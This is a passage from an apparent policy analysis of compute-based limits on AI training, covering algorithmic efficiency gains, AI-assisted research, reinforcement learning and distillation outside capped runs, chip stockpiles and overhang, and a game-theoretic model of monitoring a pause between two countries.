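The upper rows probably understate progress because they leave out most post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Epoch AI lists one estimate that early reasoning models alone brought a tenfold gain on science and mathematics tests. The lower rows may overstate progress because developers increasingly train models to do well on these benchmarks. A limit of 10^24 FLOP looks more likely to keep developers from matching an existing model for two or three years than for nine. The slower rates seem the better guide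 to how long it would keep them from going beyond existing models.

### Does a limit also slow the research?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a limit might reduce g as well as hold training compute fixed. Peter Barnett of MIRI tried to measure this effect in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their methods in detail. Where the original paper on an innovation gave enough information, he estimated the total FLOP used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

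Developing these innovations often took very little compute. The experiments that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, one 25,000th of the MIRI limit, on a single machine with eight chips of a much older type. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of FLOP because they do the same mathematics faster and need only a brief test. Some of these still need a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training across many chips, needed hardware with about the combined speed of 50 H100s.

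Barnett estimates that limiting researchers to either the compute that trained GPT-2 or the speed of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His caps are also tighter than a training limit in that they cover everything a researcher computes over some period, whereas a training limit covers one run at a time. A team could run a thousand experiments of 10^22 FLOP each without exceeding the MIRI limit, though the limit's monitors would see the chips at work.

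The compute needed to develop new algorithms is rising, though. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the FLOP used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold. Chips of the same speed became only about 1.3-fold cheaper a year, so lower prices can't explain all of this growth. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow research after all.

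The exact share is hard to trust. The study counts published experiments and misses failed attempts. Two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that most of their effort had gone into ideas that didn't work. Barnett also leaves out later tests at larger scale, secret methods at companies such as OpenAI, and everything in post-training. These omissions make research appear to need less compute than it does. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would use it more carefully and look for ideas that need less of it. He counts every innovation equally, too, so the half still possible under a cap might account for much more or much less than half the progress.

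Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, thinks the most valuable advances need large-scale compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a study in which he and colleagues there separated advances that help at any scale from those that help only in large runs. On a version of GPT-2 with about a tenth of the original's parameters, three advances of the first type together had the same effect as 3.5 times the compute. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training. They estimated from the literature that the Transformer gives a 10-fold to 50-fold gain at large scale. Josephson guesses that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

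Tom Davidson, an AI forecasting researcher, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can afford frontier runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. This is a fair answer about export controls, which might keep a country from having those chips, but a weaker one about a training limit, because a hundred H100s running for two days perform only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP.

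Training runs that count as large scale in this debate are also often well below the limit. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, the full study behind Josephson's essay, that the original Transformer beat older translation models by at least 20-fold in a run of about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. They say mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word, bring the greatest benefits in runs above 10^23 FLOP. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would leave room to discover and use either. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions could slow progress but not prevent all of it.

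Reasoning models are a better example for Josephson's side. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, and that the method became valuable at the scale of GPT-4, which used more than ten times the compute the MIRI limit would allow. A strict limit might well prevent the next discovery of that kind. But losing a method that works only above the limit doesn't slow the improvement of runs below it, and that improvement is what weakens the limit. The main concern for the formula is therefore Barnett's innovations that need little compute.

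### When AI models do the research

AI models can now do part of the research that improves efficiency, and a training limit wouldn't stop a company from running the models it already has. If these models doubled the pace of that research, each year would bring two years' worth of gains, and g would become g². A tenfold annual gain would become a hundredfold one, and the limit of 10^24 FLOP would delay Grok 4's capability by 1.4 years instead of 2.7.

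The best evidence on whether this is happening comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They estimate that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and tentatively attribute about 80% of it to the use of AI.

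If that is right, the models have sped up the part of progress that a training limit does not restrict. But the number is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

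Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained earlier rate, and AI must be a plausible cause of the speedup. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the project.

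OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures something narrower, the share of research tasks completed by the company's coding agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own. The agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They are much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for serving models (25%). OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

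People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited humans with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last much longer.

Faster research may not become a self-sustaining loop. Economists and forecasters study whether it would by using a number r, the returns to research, where doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency. If AI models also did all the research, more efficient models could do more of it, and each doubling would come sooner than the last. If r is below 1, progress would gradually slow. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1.

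Epoch AI thinks many estimates of r are wrong. Some of their assumptions make r too low, because they put efficiency gains at only threefold a year. Others make it too high, because they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. Epoch AI leans against a runaway loop because compute would hold it back. That obstacle would be strongest under a training limit, since the models could not scale up the runs in which their discoveries help most.

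A direct test by METR supports the same conclusion. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a March 2026 record in the NanoGPT speedrun. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, cut the training time by about 1% and 1.5% respectively. Human contributors had been spending roughly $2,500 worth of working time on each 1% reduction, by METR's very uncertain estimate. The test began after people had found most of the easy improvements, and stronger models have appeared since. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that models of that generation could have sustained algorithmic progress by themselves.

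The MIRI agreement leaves inference largely unrestricted on the basis of a judgement made in August 2025, but the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI weaken that judgement. By October 2026, Anthropic's models were contributing substantially to building stronger ones, though people still directed the work.

### Lowering the limit and restricting research

Supporters of training limits have two answers. One is to lower the limit as methods improve. The limit would have to fall by a factor of g every year to hold capability constant. At the tenfold rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 10^23 after one year and 10^22 after two, when it would cover projects that need only six H100s for two months. The technical body would also need to know g each year, which nobody does today.

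OpenAI has proposed, through its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, that developers publish their models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. This might help regulators track the model itself instead of the compute used to train it. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee speaking personally calls perplexity much better than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI progress. But perplexity depends on how a developer splits up text and on the data it uses, so it is hard to compare across companies. It also does not capture gains from post-training. On OpenAI's graph, it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

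Lowering the training limit also doesn't address the chips that inspectors don't monitor. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that as efficiency improves, people will be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. After one year of tenfold progress, the 16 H100s that the MIRI agreement leaves unmonitored would take only about 73 days, instead of two years, to match what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves today. Restoring the two-year margin would require lowering the monitoring threshold to one or two chips, and to a fraction of a chip after another year of such progress. Barnett writes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

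The other answer is to restrict research, so that g falls. Barnett would target work that increases general AI capabilities, along with methods for training one model across many separate sites. He leaves the exact scope open, but thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. He rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Researchers would still know the methods they had learned, whereas a government can count and move chips years after they are sold.

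Inspectors would probably struggle to verify a research ban by monitoring computers. Half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study needed no more than eight H100s, a cluster small enough to go unmonitored under the MIRI agreement. He suggests that governments could instead keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He argues that so few people can advance the frontier that others would notice if a government recruited several of them into a secret programme.

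This seems to be the least developed part of the plan. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Governments that keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them away from classified research, and a country with no secret programme would still have to convince its rivals that it had none. Barnett offers the interviews as one possible approach and cites no trial of them. Interviews would also work less well as AI models did more of the research, because a government can't interview a model in someone else's data centre. Barnett accepts that restrictions on people would then be far less effective, and that governments would have to monitor inference instead.

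## Capability gained outside the capped training run

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of the compute used to train a model, so a regulator could learn most of what mattered from the size of that stage. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, argues that this is becoming less true. Developers now get much of their capability from other uses of compute, which a training limit might undercount or miss entirely.

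Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold yearly efficiency gain already includes gains from the later stages of training, so multiplying it by the gains from reinforcement learning or distillation would count those gains twice.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning (RL), a developer gives a pre-trained model a problem, scores its many attempts, and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute among producing the attempts, updating the model, and running any second model that scores them.

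The early evidence came from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably made from GPT-4o by adding reasoning training and letting the model think for longer. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same compute spent on more pre-training would hardly have changed the scores. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute the extra training used, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the longer thinking.

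DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because the scores come from one model at two points in its reinforcement learning (RL). Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after 8,000 training steps. The RL used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

OpenAI then released GPT-5, a flagship model whose final training run probably took less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training can cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million. OpenAI could have applied the methods to GPT-4.5 instead, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time and the experimental compute while competitors were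 winning customers. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5.

A training limit modelled on existing law would count reinforcement learning (RL). The 2023 US executive order added pre-training and post-training compute together, and California's law does much the same. But by this count, o1-high would have used less than 10% more training compute than GPT-4o. Epoch AI also finds that the rules leave out the compute spent on reward models, the separate models that score a model's attempts during RL. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

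Under a limit that counts RL, developers would fairly soon run out of gains that take little compute. Post-training once took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and by one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could scale it tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would use as much compute as pre-training after eight months. A developer already at the limit could then add RL only by cutting pre-training, which has a drawback. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the coding company Cursor got better results from RL after improving the model's pre-training.

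### How developers now divide their compute

RL has since grown and now seems to take most of the compute at the leading companies. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic, combined, divide their compute. Pre-training falls from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. Everything else, including inference, rises from 28% to 38%. Lambert took the chart from a news site, and its later quarters are projections, so the direction is more reliable than the exact shares.

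Smaller companies also describe a shift toward reinforcement learning (RL). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says the company scaled up RL 20-fold on the pre-trained model it already had, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pre-training. In Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026), Scale AI, which helps developers train their models, said that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale AI sells this work, so it has a reason to talk up the trend.

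Much of the 55% is probably experimentation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent only 9.6% of its 2024 research and development (R&D) compute spending on the runs that produced released models. The shares for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A limit on the size of one run would affect that spending only where a single experiment was very large.

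Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

Academic studies of how best to split compute between pre-training and RL give RL a smaller share than the SemiAnalysis figures do. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the ideal share for RL rises from about 20% to 28% as models grow from 50 million to 680 million parameters. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pre-training the largest share, and the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then falls. Both papers study models far smaller or simpler than commercial ones. They also assume the budget is for a single model, whereas a company can pre-train once and then run RL on that model many times. If their results hold for large models, a developer forced to shrink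 its pre-training would lose more than the SemiAnalysis figures suggest.

### Longer reasoning and better tools

A company can also improve a finished model's answers by using more compute for each one, so that the model works through more intermediate steps or tries several approaches before it replies. Epoch AI finds that when this extra inference can solve a task at all, it is often more efficient than extra reinforcement learning (RL). But RL can also let a model solve new tasks that no amount of additional reasoning would, so longer reasoning only partly replaces training.

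Tools also make models more capable. OpenAI's o3 did much better on tests when it could use tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes Claude far better at programming by connecting it to outside tools and databases.

Extra reasoning when a model is used would not count towards a training limit, including the one in the MIRI agreement, because it involves no training. Cost holds this channel back, since the user pays for the extra reasoning every time, but the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

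### Distillation

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". At each point in a text, the teacher scores every possible next word, and the student learns to reproduce those scores. The scores contain more information than the text alone because they also show which other words were likely. A developer that can't see the scores can still train on the teacher's written answers, as Chinese companies have done with American models.

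DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train the original. Meta used distillation to make its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth. According to Lambert, several developers now train a separate specialist for each subject, all from the same starting model, and then distil the specialists into one student.

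The compute used to produce a student model includes its own training, the teacher model's training and the teacher's generation of outputs for the student. Epoch AI says current policies typically count only the first. The EU's Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the US executive order left out. For Microsoft's phi-4, which learned partly from text written by GPT-4o, generating synthetic data took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training compute budget.

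The omission matters a good deal for a strict limit because the teacher models already exist. A student trained with just under 10^24 FLOP could learn from a model trained with 100 times as much, and only the student's compute would count toward the limit. Inspectors under the MIRI agreement could refuse to put distillation on their list of approved methods, but runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. If a student learned from ten specialist models, a regulator would also have to decide whether to count one training run or eleven. Whatever the rule, Ansari notes that regulators cannot independently check for distillation or fine-tuning used to get around a threshold.

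### Further training of an existing model

A developer can skip most of the cost of pre-training by starting from a model that someone else has published. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Cursor continued the pre-training on data weighted towards code, then ran large-scale RL in an environment that closely imitated its own product. Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, used the same base model and recipe and ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

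If regulators started a new count whenever a model changed hands, companies could take turns improving the same model, each staying under the limit. California's law partly prevents this by counting the compute for a developer's later changes toward the original run's total. The MIRI agreement's ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on such training would have blocked R1-Zero's RL run in early 2025. DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1-Zero, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so R1-Zero's RL must have taken around 6 × 10^23, six times the ceiling. But the ceiling would restrict less as RL methods became more efficient, just as the main limit would.

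### Training needs thousands of chips, running a few

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model today takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and notes that a cluster of only a few can then run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to go unmonitored under the MIRI agreement could hold one of these models.

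This makes the timing of a limit very important. If governments adopt one before anybody has trained a dangerous model, they have to watch a modest number of very large sites. If they adopt it afterwards, the limit still blocks larger successors, but the dangerous model can run almost anywhere.

A government that deleted a model could not convince its rivals that it had done so. Developers spread copies of a model across many chips and save it repeatedly during training, and Barnett points out that nobody has a way to prove that every copy is gone. Rivals would therefore want to monitor inference at the developer's sites and at any cluster big enough to run a stolen copy. If the developer had already published the weights, Barnett thinks stopping people from running them could become effectively impossible.

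Anyone may be able to download a dangerous model soon after the first one is built. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough for a personal computer trailed the frontier by less than a year.

### What a limit on hardware would reach

A few chips can run a model, but not many copies of it at once. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory in all AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33–171 million frontier-model agents working at the same time. To run even a thousandth of that number, for instance to automate its research, a company would need a very large and visible data centre. Barnett similarly argues that if longer reasoning makes a model dangerous only when it uses a great deal of compute, only large clusters could supply that compute, and inspectors would already be watching those.

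Large-scale RL also needs many chips. Lambert cites a Microsoft production run in which the median attempt at a software engineering task lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns, compared with seven minutes for a mathematics or science problem. Denain and Wu assume that RL uses a much smaller fraction of a chip's peak speed than pre-training does. The same number of FLOP therefore requires more chips or more time, so a limit on hardware would restrain RL more than one would expect from its FLOP count.

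A limit on hardware also forces companies to choose how to use their chips, which a limit on training runs doesn't. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that companies face a three-way trade-off between pre-training, post-training and inference. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that a 10^27 FLOP training run in 2025 would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. If a government had banned that run, OpenAI could have used those chips for reinforcement learning or inference. With a cap on its total chips, using more of them for pre-training, post-training or inference would have left fewer for the other two.

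A hardware limit would probably restrain large-scale RL, heavy further training, mass production of synthetic data and inference for large numbers of agents. It would probably do little to restrain distillation into a small student model, light fine-tuning, or anything a single copy of a dangerous model can do by thinking for longer. Developers may also learn to spread large training runs efficiently over many sites, in which case the limit would have to cover small clusters as well as large ones.

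Governments would also have to choose the right unit for a cap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the computing speed of the same chips grew only 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI's model estimates that Nvidia's newer GB300 chip has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200 (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026), though in a check with a real AI model the GB300 reached only about half its predicted output. A stockpile cap written in H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

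## Chip stockpiles during a pause and after it

A limit on training can have different effects in its first year and its fifth because the stock of chips keeps changing. If governments stop large training runs but let factories keep making chips, developers will have far more chips in three years than they have today. If governments stop chip production instead, developers will still have their existing chips until those wear out.

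### How a stock of chips changes

Factories add chips to the stock, and chips leave it when they fail or when their owners scrap them for better ones:

stock next year = stock this year + production − retirement

The table applies this sum to the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them in that year. The assumption that a fifth of the stock retires each year is only illustrative.

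| Rule | Stock after three years (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Ban on new production | 10 |
| World holdings capped at 20 million | 20 |
| Production held at its 2025 rate | 42 |
| Limit on training runs only, with production growing 2.5-fold a year | 300 |

Under the holdings cap, chipmakers could only replace the 4 million chips that retire each year, less than a third of what they sold in 2025. A worldwide cap on holdings therefore also limits production, but a cap on one company or country doesn't, because chipmakers can sell to someone else. Without a cap, if production stayed at its 2025 rate, the stock would grow to 65 million chips and then level off, because as many chips would retire each year as were made.

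The last row has a large and growing compute overhang, meaning compute that accumulates while a rule restricts its use for training and that developers could train on as soon as the rule ends. The chips could serve customers for years before then.

Any training limit well below what existing chips can do creates some overhang. Capping chip holdings or production stops or slows the growth of that overhang but doesn't remove it.

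### When power and components run short

Physical shortages can slow the growth of the stock of installed chips without any treaty. When a state such as Texas pauses grid approvals for new data centres, the chips meant for those sites have to wait or go elsewhere. Existing data centres can keep training models, and factories can keep making chips. Many chips are already waiting to be installed, and a longer queue for power would add to them, so a pause on grid approvals can create its own overhang of chips in warehouses.

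A shortage of high-bandwidth memory takes effect earlier and reduces the number of new chips. But every installed chip stays in use, and the richest developers may be affected least because they can outbid everyone else. High prices also give memory makers a reason to expand.

How quickly supply recovers depends on which part of the supply chain has stopped. Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary large data centre takes one to two years to build, a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two, and a new leading-edge factory takes four to five. A production ban would therefore keep restraining developers for years after governments lifted it only if the factories had been dismantled. Chips already in storage need only a building and electricity, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

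### Why progress might jump when a pause ends

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to prevent an "intelligence explosion", a runaway loop of AI models improving AI. Compute keeps growing under the deal. In a later post on slowing American developers, *How to pace the US frontier*, the group accepts that the excess compute could cause very fast progress once an international agreement dissolves.

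Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quantifies this danger. Under Plan A, total compute would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore run 25 times faster than if it had happened in 2030, and a year of progress would take two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster, and the same progress would take less than a day.

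Unused software methods would pile up too. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. Forethought also expects that during the 2030s, more and more companies and countries will acquire enough compute for a dangerous intelligence explosion. Each would have reason to fear that another might start one first.

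The fivefold figure is a modelling estimate, and other estimates are milder. In the economic model described below, research speed grows only with the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute makes research 10 times faster at a given level of capability. Even then, a year of progress would take about five weeks.

A better objection is that compute would also have grown without a pause. With a pause, dangerous research starts later, when more chips are available, and whether that is worse depends on what people do with the extra time. If they learn how to build advanced AI safely, fast progress after the pause may be less dangerous than slower progress that started earlier without that knowledge.

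Chips might also pile up more slowly than these scenarios assume. Epoch AI argues that investors fund one expansion and then wait for the returns. This argument should apply more strongly when a company can't use the next batch of chips to train a larger model. Demand for inference could still justify buying them, though. Given the revenue developers now report, purchases would probably slow rather than stop.

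Forethought adds that a faster intelligence explosion after a failed pause would make little difference to someone who thinks the present course almost certainly ends in human extinction. The overhang matters most to people who expect a shortage of compute to keep progress gradual, because a pause that removes the shortage and then collapses could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

### A model of a pause while compute grows

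An overhang can also cause trouble before a pause ends, by making it more tempting to cheat. The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), published in November. Total compute K grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(g × t)

Here K₀ is the compute at the start, t is time in months and g is the growth rate. Gan sets g so that compute doubles every six months, whether or not developers are using it for research. After a 36-month pause, compute would be 64 times its starting level.

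Capability F runs from 0, where AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Its speed of improvement is:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

The share of compute that goes to capability research is x, so x × K is the amount of research compute. The exponent ε is 0.5, so a developer needs four times the research compute to progress twice as fast. φ(F) is the help that AI gives to research, and it rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1. With half its compute on research, the leading country would get from F = 0 to F = 1 in 18 months, and the second half of that distance would take only about three of those months.

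A second country follows six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader and closes 10.6% of the gap each month. At first, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress. But if the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows and must rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

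Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes research. The leader has to detect this and restart its own research before the follower overtakes it. The time available is the response window, which equals the follower's catch-up time minus any delay in restarting.

The capability gap between the two countries stays the same during the pause, but the time a secret programme would need to close it shrinks. A programme that begins in month 24 has 16 times as much compute as one that begins on the first day, so its own research runs four times as fast. Diffusion doesn't speed up with compute, so the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 rather than to three. A monitoring system that takes ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, when the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up.

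### How long both countries would accept the pause

Faster detection costs more, and each country must think the agreement is worth the expense. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and isn't caught within the window, and 1.0 if both race. If a country is caught cheating within the window, both race. With these payoffs, a country has no incentive to cheat if its chance of being caught within the window is at least 32%.

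If inspectors would uncover a breach at an average rate of m per month, their chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). Setting this to 32% gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

m = 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, deterrence requires m to be about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, but monitoring reduces that gain by 27 × m, so neither will accept an m above 0.056. The required m rises as the window shortens, and it reaches this limit at 6.89 months. With any shorter window, the monitoring needed for deterrence would outweigh the gain from cooperating.

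| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries per month) | Would both countries accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement is sustainable until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts until month 31.8. The example ends there because too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. A one-month delay in restarting moves the date earlier, to month 14.8. Committing both countries to equal amounts of safety research moves it later, to month 25.5, because cooperation is then safer and so worth more to each.

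A 32% chance of detection deters a country that calculates exactly as the model assumes. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. Governments that wanted better odds would need more monitoring from the start and could sustain it for less time.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the inputs illustrative, and those for how much countries value survival or winning are not based on evidence. The 12-month catch-up time comes from the AI Futures Project, which judged that China trails the United States by about four to eight months but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China learns so much from American models. Gan chose the follower's settings to reproduce that 12-month figure and derived the 81% share for diffusion partly from it, so neither result independently confirms it.

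The exact dates depend heavily on the assumed risks of catastrophe. The payoffs assume a 40% risk if both countries race and 10% if both pause, but the physical part of the model gives 80% and 2.3%. When Gan uses the second pair of figures in the game, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, and the follower knows this. In a version where racing is much less risky, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

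Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. Yet in the main example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to reach F = 1, in month 39.6. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it before its rival retook the lead.

Countries that are more closely matched have less time for an agreement. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the original cost of monitoring. This matters for proposals that let more countries reach the frontier during a pause.

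The window still shrinks in all these variations, but only if compute keeps growing. In the example, compute grows about ninefold by month 18.9. That would take 24 months at the rate the world's stock grew in 2025, which was threefold a year, and about 32 months at the 2.25-fold yearly growth that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025. If the stock stopped growing, the catch-up time would stop falling, so Gan's model in effect supports adding a cap on production to any long limit on training.

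The simulation also gives some support to the objection that a pause can be worth the overhang it creates. If both countries comply with a 24-month pause, and the first to reach F = 1 can end the danger from the other, the pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, even though compute grows throughout. If the first country can't end that danger, the pause cuts the risk from 99% to 79%.

### Chips that governments cannot find

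A production cap does not limit chips already sold. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding old ones. Smugglers leave no sales or bank records for investigators to follow. Some states will refuse to take part, and others may keep chips in military data centres that they won't open to foreigners.

A state that expects a ban may also stockpile chips beforehand, so that it has unmonitored compute once the ban takes effect. Barnett offers this as a possibility and cites no case of it, but the incentive is clear. Long public negotiations over a limit would give every government that doubted it time to buy chips, and the register of chips would then already be incomplete when the rules for moving them to declared sites took effect.

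Most AI compute is now in relatively few large data centres. The interview summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) puts the share in large, declarable sites at about 99%, and Kokotajlo, the interviewee, expects any project on smuggled chips to fall behind the legal ones. But whether a training limit can be broken depends on the number of missing chips, which Barnett warns could be dangerous even if the share is small. If 1% of 20 million chips were missing, a state that gathered all 200,000 could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in two months, 300 times the MIRI limit. No state is likely to get them all, but less than 1% of them would be enough to break the limit.

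Tighter caps on chip production also make hidden chips more valuable to a cheater. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.5% of a world stock of 20 million but only 0.03% of a stock of 300 million. This is one reason the AI Futures Project prefers to let the legal stock grow.

Consumer chips could eventually matter too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A proposes tradable quotas for them, or designs that can't train AI, if production looks likely to roughly double.

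Barnett rates losing track of old chips and losing track of new ones as both difficult to reverse. If chips were widely dispersed, the loss might be effectively permanent. Chips in a few secret government sites would be easier to recover, though only with a great deal of political will. If rivals stopped trusting the monitoring equipment, they might have to switch the chips off, which would end the income from inference that makes a pause bearable for companies.

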